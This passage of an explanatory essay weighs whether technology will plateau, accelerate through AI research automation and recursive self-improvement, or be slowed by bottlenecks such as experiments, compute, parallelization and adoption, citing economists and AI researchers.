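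The software figure starts from the human brain, which Forethought estimates does about $10^{24}$ operations in a lifetime of learning. A future model trained with $10^{29}$ operations would use 100,000 times as many. If it were about as capable as a person, training could in principle become at least 100,000 times more efficient. Forethought then multiplies this by another $10^4$ to $10^{10}$, because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution is unlikely to have found the best way to learn. This second factor is mostly guesswork, and Forethought presents the whole calculation as a rough note. With the energy available on Earth, the three sources multiply to about $10^{23}$.

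The practical limits on AI are much closer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts that the largest training runs will grow about another 10,000-fold before power and other constraints stop them, probably in less than a decade. These estimates suggest that AI is very far from its own limits and could do a huge amount of research, but they don't measure how much technology as a whole can still improve. Willems could accept them and still think there is little left for that research to discover.

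### When a technology has no successor

The main objection to Willems is that when one technology stops improving, engineers often find another that does the same job better, as they did when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. This is already happening with solar cells, where researchers have put a layer of perovskite, another light-absorbing material, on top of a silicon cell. The perovskite makes better use of high-energy light than silicon does, and the silicon uses much of the light that passes through. These tandem cells have converted more than 34% of the energy in sunlight into electricity, well above the limit for silicon alone.

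Willems replies that a technology may have no successor where physics sets the limit. No new spacecraft will travel faster than light, and no new engine will violate the laws of thermodynamics. He thinks the burden of proof is on people who expect undiscovered physics to provide a way around such limits.

The laws of physics do limit technology, but most of them leave a lot of room for progress. Horgan imagines a spaceship travelling at a million miles an hour, more than ten times as fast as any spacecraft of the time. It would take about 3,000 years to reach Alpha Centauri, whereas light takes a little over four. The ship could become several hundred times faster before it approached the speed of light. Willems points out that $E = mc^2$ also limits how much energy nuclear fuel can release, but present reactors release only about one twenty-thousandth of that amount.

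Technologies tend to be far from the limits that apply to every possible design. The nearer limits often apply to a single design, such as a solar cell made only of silicon. Large electric motors are an exception. The best ones already turn more than 95% of the electricity they use into motion, so a successor could be only slightly more efficient, though it might be cheaper or lighter.

A list of technologies that have levelled off is also a biased sample. Companies put the most effort into improving things that are already useful and well understood, so at any time many familiar technologies will be near their limits. An accurate list written in 1900 could have included sailing ships, canals and steam engines, but it would have given no hint of aircraft or computers. Willems is right that nobody can promise more such successors. But to show that a plateau is inevitable soon, he would need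 a reason to think there are no more, and his examples do not provide one.

### A plateau that is certain but distant

A person can reject Willems's argument and still believe that technology will stop improving one day. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes a "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless people effectively stop trying to advance science and technology, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, and so reach technological maturity. Neglecting a technology would only delay it, because better instruments and wider knowledge would eventually make it achievable with very little effort.

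The conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, no matter how long people tried. Or people might do research forever without building some technology that they could have built. Research might also stop early, in which case the conjecture would not apply.

Bostrom considers why technology might level off permanently not far above its present level. One possible reason is physical law, which he rejects because he sees no fundamental obstacle to technologies that would transform human life. Another is difficulty. If progress requires many steps but each is feasible, it will take longer but will not stop. A permanent barrier would require something like an enormously complex machine that engineers could not test in parts or improve by trial and error. Such barriers would also have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, since any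 one of them might be enough to transform the human condition.

The third reason is that people might decide to stop developing technology. Every country and underground group would have to obey this decision for tens of thousands of years. Bostrom adds that the means of enforcing it, such as technology for controlling people's motives, might change human life so much that the result would no longer count as a plateau in his sense.

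This is a strong argument against a permanent plateau, but a much weaker one against a plateau of a few centuries. Bostrom deliberately sets timescales aside by asking sceptics whether they think a technology is impossible, or only that it will not arrive in 50, 200 or 10,000 years. For most practical purposes, a delay of 10,000 years would be as bad as impossibility. Willems himself says that nobody can tell whether the next breakthrough will take years, decades or centuries.

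Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, uses economic growth to argue that present rates of progress cannot last for long by historical standards. If the world economy grows by 2% a year, it doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it will have multiplied by

$$1.02^{8200} \approx 3 \times 10^{70}$$

Our galaxy probably contains fewer than $10^{70}$ atoms, and nobody could get beyond it in that time without travelling faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes a similar, earlier calculation by the economist Robin Hanson. He used a faster growth rate, with the economy doubling every 15 years, which multiplies it by $10^{200}$ in ten thousand years.

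An obvious objection is that economic value can grow without using more material, since a better film or medicine can be worth more than an old one without containing more atoms. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky responds by imagining a year of life so good that each second is worth as much as everything the world economy now produces in a year. At 2% annual growth, the economy would take about 9,150 years to produce as much value as one person living such a year for every atom in the galaxy. After another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to be about 20 billion times better still. Karnofsky does not claim that this is strictly impossible, but he sees no good reason to expect it.

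The calculation gives an upper limit on how long growth can continue, and growth could end much earlier. The calculation also concerns economic output, which is not quite the same as technology. Inventors might still make discoveries after the economy stopped growing, but those discoveries could not keep adding 2% a year to the value of what people produce.

Karnofsky, like Horgan, regards the past few centuries as a brief exception in human history. Horgan infers that progress will probably slow down. Karnofsky thinks growth could instead speed up until it reaches its limits, or that a catastrophe could end it, and he doesn't consider gradual stagnation the most likely outcome. An economy that doubled every year would reach those limits in at most about 250 years, and one that doubled every month in at most about 20, so even a plateau far above present technology could begin within a human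 lifetime.

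## The view that progress speeds up past the human level

On another view, progress would start to speed up once AI reached roughly the human level. Growth in effective compute would keep increasing the number of AIs doing research, and they could also work faster than people and share what they learned. Some would work on improving AI itself.

### Copies that share what they learn

A trained AI model is a file, so a copy has exactly the same skills as the original. If the file includes a record of the model's past work, the copy starts with that experience too. A human chemist needs years to train a successor and never passes on everything she knows.

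Genewein and colleagues list several more advantages of this kind. Current models can read several books in seconds. More computing power can make a system think faster or follow more lines of thought at once. Copies of one model can also pool what they learn by averaging the adjustments that training makes to their internal numbers, whereas people have to put their knowledge into words to share it. Pooling has limits, though, because a system cannot always learn how to act from a record of what another system did.

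These advantages grow as computers improve, while human brains stay the same. This is the main reason Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence. Their claim is mainly about groups of AI systems. They also point out that present systems already beat people at many tasks, so the first one to match people at nearly everything will be far better than people at some things.

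The number of copies could be very large from the start. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many researchers a single company's computers could replace. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper puts OpenAI's capacity at about $10^{13}$ tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the paper treats as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. The paper allows for an error of a factor of ten either way.

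This estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's models. OpenAI would also have to take all of those computers away from its customers. But even a hundredth of the central estimate would be 200,000 researchers.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse turn this argument into a forecast. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and use 4% in their calculations. AI's total cognitive labour grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing power used to run AI systems grows about 2.5-fold and each unit of it does about ten times as much work as the year before. A 25-fold increase is a rise of 2,400%, which is 600 times 4%. They therefore claim that AI's cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans.

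Comparing percentages exaggerates the gap. At these rates, human effort doubles in about 18 years and AI effort in about 11 weeks, roughly 80 times as fast. The comparison also includes gains from better chips and software only for AI, although better tools make human researchers more productive too. Even so, a gap a tenth as large would still be enormous.

Growth in AI research effort has little effect on total research effort for now, because people do most of the thinking. Once AI and human effort are about equal, the total starts to grow at nearly the AI rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine starting with AI equivalent to 100,000 expert researchers. If that effort grew 25-fold a year, it would match the world's ten million or so human researchers in about 17 months and equal eight billion researchers after about three and a half years.

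MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard economic model to estimate how much technological progress research effort produces. The model accounts for research getting harder and for people getting in one another's way when they work on a field at the same time. A simpler calculation, which leaves out the second effect, shows why they get their result. Suppose that the level of technology depends only on the total research ever done, and call this year's effort one unit. If effort grows by 4% a year, the next century will add about 1,240 units. If effort doubles every year, a single decade will add 1,023 units, and so bring as much progress as 95 years of the slower growth. This holds however quickly research gets harder, because the same discoveries take the same total effort in both cases.

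MacAskill and Moorhouse's own model gives a similar result. Achieving a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow at least 600-fold, or nearly double every year.

In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing by the time AI matches human researchers, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Models still become 2.5 times as efficient each year, and the computing power for running them doubles, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. In their model, that growth produces more than three hundred years of progress. In the aggressive scenario, effort grows 25-fold a year.

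They multiply the required growth by about ten, to 10,000-fold, to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Growth in the conservative scenario still exceeds this by a factor of a thousand. A later passage in the paper puts conservative growth at ten-billion-fold, which does not match the paper's table, but the conclusion holds with the table's lower figure. They conclude that a century of progress in less than a decade is more likely than not.

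The allowance for experiments is a guess, and the forecast depends heavily on it. If it is right, AI research effort must grow about 2.5-fold a year for the forecast to come true, which is well below present growth. In fields that have to wait years for experiments, extra thinking may help very little. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that their forecast of a century of progress in a decade is an average over all fields. They think it could come true even if medicine made no progress, as long as mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation advanced quickly enough.

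### The Moore's law example

Genewein and colleagues apply similar reasoning to chip research, which has clearly become harder. They cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping Moore's law going now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. The industry took decades to build that workforce.

If AI could do the same research, its workforce would grow with effective compute. At tenfold growth a year, the time needed for an 18-fold increase is

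$$\frac{\log 18}{\log 10} \approx 1.26 \text{ years}$$

or about 15 months. Part of the tenfold growth comes from spending more on hardware, so Genewein and colleagues note that the increase would take somewhat longer on a fixed budget. With their estimates for cheaper computation and better algorithms alone, growth would be 4.5-fold a year and the increase would take just under two years.

The effort could grow another 18-fold in the following two years. Chip research would slow down only if its difficulty rose about as much every two years as it did over the decades since the 1970s. That could happen near a physical limit, but it would be a very sudden change. The example covers only the thinking part of research, and chip designers also need factories and test equipment. Genewein and colleagues conclude that rising difficulty may be only a minor obstacle, because the claim that millions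 of artificial researchers would make almost no difference requires a strong assumption.

### Four routes beyond the human level

So far the argument requires only that AI researchers be as good as people. Genewein and colleagues also ask how AI could reach superintelligence. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem using 2010 technology. By their standard, a superintelligent system would reliably do better than this group in nearly every field, and might take a tenth of the time.

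The most familiar route is to keep scaling up, with larger models, more data and more computing power. This has worked well for a decade, but more computing power helps most when the method is already good. Chess programs, for example, get stronger when they can search through more moves, but even the fastest computer would be far too slow if it tried to examine every possible continuation. The programs play well because they have good ways of choosing which moves to consider.

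Better methods are a separate route past the human level. Developers are trying to give models lasting memory and the ability to keep learning after release. More radical changes might replace today's neural networks altogether or run AI on hardware that works more like a brain. Genewein and colleagues consider such changes nearly impossible to predict, so a forecast should neither rely on them nor rule them out.

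Collectives are another route past the human level. AI systems could work together in organisations like companies, and they could also trade services in markets, where prices would direct each system to the work it did best. How much a group gained from extra members would depend partly on how easily it could divide the task.

The last route is recursive improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Genewein and colleagues compare it with how human abilities have grown. Better code and chip designs correspond to genetic evolution. Papers, proofs and software tools correspond to culture, because later systems can build on them without repeating the work. The game-playing program AlphaZero improved in this second way, by searching for good moves, learning from the results and using what it learned to search better. Division of labour can also reinforce itself, because it frees resources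 for more workers and further specialisation. Even with all the right physics books, Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food.

AI developers can follow all of these routes at once, and success on one would help with the others. Progress is therefore less likely to stop near the human level, since something would have to block every route. A general shortage of computing power might do that, because more computing power makes every route easier. Genewein and colleagues do not claim that any particular route will succeed, and they think recursive improvement may stop producing gains fairly quickly.

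### AI that improves AI

Chan and colleagues focus on recursive improvement, particularly a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating with no growth in hardware. Software progress could speed up first because a company can use a better model almost immediately, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build.

Earlier technologies have also helped to improve themselves, as when engineers use computers to design better chips. But people still did most of the work, so a faster chip sped up only a small part of the design process. As AI takes over more of AI research, each improvement speeds up a larger share of the work that leads to the next one. Anthropic says the share of its approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

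To estimate how fast progress could become, Chan and colleagues assume that AI has taken over all AI research. If $A$ is the quality of AI software, their equation for its growth rate becomes

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{0.39}$$

where $c$ sets the initial pace. The exponent comes from historical data on three areas of AI research, for which the central estimates of $r$, the returns to research, lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Each time software quality doubles, the growth rate rises by about 31%, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. The authors set the first doubling at 4.5 months, which is about the recent pace. After nine doublings, or roughly 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as now, and AI would improve as much in five weeks as it now does in a year.

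The equation leaves out shortages of data and of computing power for experiments, and it assumes that the exponent stays constant. It can't hold for long, because if the doublings kept shortening in the same way, software quality would become infinite after about 19 months, less than two months after the ninth doubling. Chan and colleagues recognise that such models break down at this point, because researchers have to solve some problems one after another and hardware can run only so fast. They also expect $r$ to fall below 1 eventually, as AI approaches its physical limits. Progress would then slow down, though perhaps at a level far above the human one.

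The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. It is possible only if the time needed to complete each cycle of the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. Suppose each new generation of AI always takes three months, but the first doubles its predecessor's ability, the second quadruples its predecessor's and the third multiplies its predecessor's by eight. Ability would grow much faster than exponentially but still be finite on any given date. Training runs can now take three months or more, so this limit matters in practice, though it does not exclude a tenfold speed-up.

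Chan and colleagues call the evidence for their scenario preliminary and sometimes mixed. They think productivity gains from AI are not yet large enough to start an intelligence explosion, but are probably getting close. METR's later estimate that AI use explains most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic is consistent with this view, because people there still direct the work. Several of the researchers work for AI companies, which might benefit from exaggerated expectations. But they ask governments to monitor those companies more closely and to prepare ways of constraining them, so commercial interest does not obviously explain their conclusions.

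Even if AI itself improved this quickly, other technology might not. Chan and colleagues accept that superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, given how long experiments, supply chains and regulation can take.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that an intelligence explosion will quickly make self-improving AI orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that this would require an implausible kind of growth. Growth rarely keeps accelerating for a long time, so he thinks the claim needs unusually strong evidence. He also expects growth to slow down because good ideas become harder to find, a single step that is hard to improve can hold up the rest, and physical resources eventually run short.

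Genewein and colleagues agree that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, and cite Thorstad on the point. Ord's result also supports Thorstad. But the argument from copying does not need hyperbolic growth. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI never speeds up its own improvement, and research effort grows fivefold every year. Thorstad can still ask for evidence that this growth would last, as it must, for years after AI reached the human level. But this growth is slower than the present trend, and its continuation is much harder to dismiss than an explosion.

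Thorstad's remaining objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources that go into it. Decades of exponential growth in computing power have not made computers exponentially more intelligent. This may well be true of individual systems, but a company that doubles its computing power can run twice as many AI researchers even if it can't make any of them more intelligent. Small gains in ability may also be worth more than they seem. Human researchers differ only modestly in brain size and years of education, yet MacAskill and Moorhouse note that in some fields the best are hundreds of times as productive as their colleagues.

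### Chollet on minds and civilisations

In 2017, before large language models existed, the AI researcher François Chollet argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* that there is no such thing as general intelligence. A mind is good at particular problems in particular surroundings, and people as gifted as Einstein have died without getting the chance to do physics. Most human ability also lies outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions. Chollet concluded that no single mind could design a greater one by itself, because only a whole civilisation improves its own abilities.

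This argument works well against Good's picture of one brilliant machine that redesigns itself. It is much weaker against the prospect of a million AI researchers, who would have access to the same books and tools as people and could build their own institutions. If civilisations are what improve themselves, a much larger one should be able to do it faster.

Chollet also argued that science already improves its own methods, but its progress has not exploded. The number of scientists has grown exponentially, while progress has in his view been roughly steady. He attributed this to problems getting harder and to the difficulty of sharing knowledge among more and more people.

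But progress that stays steady while effort grows steadily could still speed up if effort grew much faster. If every doubling of effort brings the same amount of progress, that amount takes about 18 years when effort grows by 4% a year, and about five months when it grows fivefold a year. Progress would then be about 40 times as fast for as long as the faster growth continued, and Chollet could still be right about science so far.

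His point about sharing knowledge is harder to answer. AI systems can exchange information much faster than people can, but nobody has yet shown that a million of them could do research together without spending most of their effort keeping track of one another.

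## The view that slow steps in research keep progress near its usual pace

Doctors have to follow patients for five years to find out whether a drug helps them survive that long. A cleverer doctor might choose a better drug to test, but would wait just as long for the result. Many economists expect steps like this to set the pace of research even after AI can do all the thinking. Technology would then keep improving, but not explosively. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks.

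Suppose a project takes ten years, with nine spent on reading, planning and calculating and one on an experiment. If AI cut the nine years to nothing, the project would take one year and so run ten times as fast. Even a far more intelligent AI could not shorten it further without changing the experiment. If thinking took only half of the time, AI could at most double the speed of research, and if it took a fifth, research would go at most 1.25 times as fast. Progress would therefore stay near its usual pace only if slow steps such as experiments already take up a large part of research time.

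### Weak links in the economy

Economists call a step that holds up everything else a weak link. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, argue that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". They build on the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that when one industry becomes much more productive than the rest, its products get cheap and it shrinks as a share of the economy. Farms produce far more per worker than they did a century ago, but people cannot eat ten times as much, so farming is now a small share of a rich country's economy. Even farms that needed no workers would make such a country only slightly richer.

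This could explain why growth stayed fairly steady through most of the twentieth century while machines took over one job after another. In one of the chapter's examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Machines eventually do almost everything, but the economy grows at a steady rate and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to people are essential and expensive. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites a study of American data by Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, which found that uneven innovation across industries has slowed overall productivity growth.

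The strength of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. If $\sigma$ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and an infinite amount of one still produces a finite output. Suppose AI became infinitely productive at all the tasks that now account for a share $s$ of the economy, while everything else stayed the same. Output would grow by a factor of

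$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this to mental work, which they put at roughly a third of the economy. With their preferred value of 0.3 for $\sigma$, infinitely productive AI would raise output by less than 20%. The gain is very sensitive to $\sigma$. It rises to 50% at a value of 0.5, and output more than triples at 0.75.

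Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which machines gradually take over both production and research. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In a more extreme simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. These numbers come from a preliminary draft. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT how quickly machines had taken over tasks in the past, a step they call heroic.

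The simulation results depend heavily on how quickly machines take over tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American business would have had 87% less productivity growth since 1950 if machines had taken over no further tasks. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of the framework but expects machines to take over tasks sooner, so it predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The post responds to a version of the paper in which growth reached 13% by then in the fastest scenario.

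The slower forecast is probably too low if AI already matches human researchers. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) points out that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. An AI that matched human researchers could make those decisions too. The remaining weak links in research would be those that thinking doesn't remove, such as laboratory work and waiting for results.

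### Experiments and clinical trials

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the weak-link argument to research. He finds that if a superintelligent AI did 90% of the tasks that human researchers do now, progress could be up to 225 times as fast. This limit is surprisingly high, given that the ten-year project could run only ten times as fast.

The difference is that he lets laboratories move their budgets. Once AI does nine-tenths of the work for almost nothing, a laboratory can put ten times as many people on the remaining tenth. Removing most of the work makes research ten times as fast, and the extra people multiply its speed by ten again. He gets the last factor, 2.25, by assuming that the machines researchers already use, which take about a third of research spending, also become infinitely productive. If AI could take over only a quarter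 of the human tasks, research could speed up at most fourfold.

So it matters a great deal whether more money can speed up the slow step. Ten times as many technicians can prepare samples nearly ten times as fast, but a five-year patient study takes five years however many doctors work on it. The lower limit applies to steps that take a fixed time.

Jones's calculation uses a $\sigma$ of 0.5. In support, he cites a study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which found complementarity in all of the hundreds of research fields they examined, with a typical $\sigma$ close to 0.5. The study compared the contributions of different people, not of people and machines, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. He also points out that his computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

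AI also cannot replace microscopes or particle accelerators by reasoning alone. If AI did half of the work that machines now do in research, and did it infinitely well, while people kept their present tasks, progress would speed up by only 44%. Jones therefore expects the effect of AI to vary widely between fields. Superintelligent AI could speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, but might speed up drug development and particle physics only modestly.

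Slow experiments slow progress less if many can run at the same time. Suppose a drug takes five years to design and seven years to test. If AI did the design work instantly, each drug would arrive after seven years instead of twelve, which is only 1.7 times as fast. But if AI also proposed ten times as many good candidates, and there were enough money and patients to test them all, ten times as many drugs would arrive each year. Long trials would slow progress most when the next idea depended on the result of the last trial.

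### Computing power for AI experiments

AI research depends on computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers whether there might not be enough to run the AI researchers, to carry out their experiments or to train the next model. A software intelligence explosion, which by definition gets no extra hardware, would be especially vulnerable to a shortage of computing power for experiments.

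*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. If they can do so easily ($\sigma$ above 1), an explosion is possible as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If $\sigma$ is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power eventually limits what any number of researchers can do. An explosion would then require each improvement in AI software to make the next one so much easier that even a fixed human staff could set off the explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

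They estimated $\sigma$ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When computing power gets cheaper relative to staff, a company will use more of it per person, and it will use much more if one can easily replace the other. The simplest version of their equation is

$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{c} + \text{constant}$$

where $K$ is the computing power a company devotes to research, $H$ is its number of staff, $w$ is the average wage and $c$ is the price of computing power. The estimate for $\sigma$ was 2.58, so halving the relative price of computing power went with about six times as much of it per employee. That would make researchers and computing power easy to substitute.

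But this version treats a given amount of computing power as equally useful every year. As models grow, it takes more computing power to test an idea on a model close to the best available. Whitfill and Wu therefore also measured research capacity as the number of these experiments a company could afford. Computing power got much cheaper, but each experiment needed so much more of it that the price per experiment rose faster than wages. With this measure, the estimate for $\sigma$ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would contribute nothing without more experiments.

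Neither estimate is strong evidence, because there were only 27 observations and no direct data on how much computing power each company used for research. Whitfill and Wu took a report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the lower estimate could be badly wrong. But if the simpler version were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer.

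If the lower estimate is about right, more hardware would speed up AI research only if it grew faster than the models being tested. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models how AI takes over research tasks from people, leaves this problem out by design. Its conditions for an intelligence explosion would be too easy to meet if experiments turned out to limit the pace of research.

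### Using many researchers at once

Even with unlimited computers, a million AI researchers might struggle to work in parallel. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) asks readers to imagine trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

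Standard growth models allow extra researchers to become less and less useful, but they still assume that enough of them could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, replaces this assumption with a ceiling:

$$\text{useful research effort} = \min(\text{available effort},\ \text{effort that can work in parallel})$$

The ceiling depends on what he calls parallelization technology, meaning anything that helps researchers divide up work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is one example.

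AI research would need such technology for two reasons. Some calculations in a training run can't start until earlier ones finish, so speeding them up takes faster chips rather than more chips. Researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work, which may be hard for copies of a single model because they tend to share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, but says today's are much less varied.

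Once AI takes over all research, the outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the available effort, the ceiling makes no difference, and the usual arguments for an explosion hold. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, AI may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

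Trammell thinks an explosion is still probable. AI systems may be much easier to coordinate than people, so replacing people with them could raise the ceiling a lot in one jump. But he notes that hardly anyone has studied how fast it would rise after that. This can't be determined from past data, because research has usually been limited by the number of researchers rather than by ways to use them. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

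### Adoption by firms and regulators

An invention changes little until people use it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology". In Genewein and colleagues' summary of this view, even AGI might change the world no more than the internet or smartphones did, and slowly enough for societies to adapt. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* similarly argues that new ideas will still face barriers to implementation, even if they come from the "country of geniuses" in a data centre that Anthropic hopes for.

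Electricity is a good precedent. American factories took decades to get most of the benefit of electric motors because they first had to replace layouts designed around a single steam engine. Hospitals and power companies may be at least as slow to reorganise around AI, and regulators often have good reasons to make them wait.

Slow adoption would not necessarily slow discovery. Mathematicians could prove new theorems even if no company ever used them, and AI companies' research with their own models would be little affected. But slow adoption would slow research that depends on earlier inventions being in wide use, such as studies of how a treatment works in millions of patients.

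Slow adoption might not delay harmful uses of AI. Charles Jones warns that weak links could delay the benefits of AI while bringing its risks forward, because breaking a single link can cause great damage. The need for regulatory approval, for example, would not delay someone using AI to attack the financial system.

### What happened when AI sped up coding

The best field evidence so far comes from software development. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The effects below are for developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work alone.

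| Measure of output | With AI tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose 180%, but releases rose only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute most of the difference to work that people still had to do, such as reviewing code and preparing it for release. Their results imply a $\sigma$ of about 0.25 between AI output and human effort, close to the value that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy.

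The number of new apps on the Apple, Google and Chrome stores has risen since mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months has not. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find the good ones. The data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use and has little information about quality. Counting releases would also understate the gain if developers put more improvements into each one. People were still reviewing the code, so the results show how much a human weak link can hold back present tools. An AI with human-level research capability could also do the reviewing, so the same gap might not persist. Better AI reviewers would not solve the lack of users, however.

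### Amodei on returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts much of this argument but still expects very fast progress. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he suggests thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much greater intelligence helps with a given task and how soon. He expects these returns to diminish. According to a passage quoted in the forum discussion *dario amodei machines of loving grace*, AI will keep getting smarter quickly, but other factors will eventually limit what extra intelligence can achieve.

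He nevertheless forecasts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, as quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024). That is a tenfold speed-up, the same as in the project where nine-tenths of the time went on thinking. Biologists spend much of their time on experiments, so the forecast seems to require AI to make experiments much more productive too.

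Benjamin Jones's model can be used to check Amodei's forecast of a tenfold speed-up. With a $\sigma$ of 0.5, AI cannot achieve that speed-up, however intelligent it is, unless it takes over about half of the tasks that human researchers now do. If it took over 80% of them, it would also have to make the machine side of research about ten times as productive to reach a tenfold speed-up. The forecast is therefore compatible with fairly strong weak links, but it would fail if humans still had to do most of biologists' work.

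### Ways around the slow steps

A commenter on Amodei's essay doubts that anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. The doubt is reasonable because researchers have often found faster substitutes for slow experiments, though how well these work depends on the step. For example, engineers now test many aircraft designs on a computer before they build a model for the wind tunnel.

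Experiments in AI research are probably the easiest to shorten. If researchers can learn as much from a model a thousand times smaller than the best one, they can run a thousand times as many experiments on the same computers. Whitfill and Wu assume that this advantage stays constant. An AI that was better than people at predicting large-scale results from small tests would increase the advantage and loosen the limit they may have found. AI researchers could also work directly on coordination, though Trammell points out that this research would face the same limits as any other.

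Simulation can replace physical experiments where scientists already know the relevant laws and have enough computing power to simulate them. A sufficiently accurate simulator of Trammell's robot factory, for example, would let engineers test many changes at once. Simulation is much less useful for finding unknown laws, because people can only program a simulator with physics they already know.

Clinical trials can be sped up only in part. Doctors can sometimes measure an early sign of recovery instead of waiting to see who survives, and AI might find more such signs. In 2020 companies developed COVID-19 vaccines in under a year, partly by overlapping stages of testing normally run one after another. That depended more on money and cooperative regulators than on new ideas. But someone still has to check that an early sign predicts survival, and the first check requires following patients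 long enough to see who survives. Researchers would also have to wait twenty years to observe harms that take that long to appear.

AI could also avoid slow steps by working mostly on problems that have few of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on this when they say that a century of progress in a decade would not require progress in medicine. The weak-link argument partly counters their claim. If mathematics and software advance enormously while medicine and construction barely change, more software will add less and less to people's lives, as more food does now. Whether that would count as a century of progress depends on whether the measure is knowledge or quality of life.

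Adoption is the hardest step to get around by research alone. AI can prepare an application to a regulator in minutes and make its evidence much stronger, which would help where officials are short of staff or information. But it cannot shorten a waiting period that voters want to keep, unless it changes their minds.

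## Can AI discover what no human has taught it?

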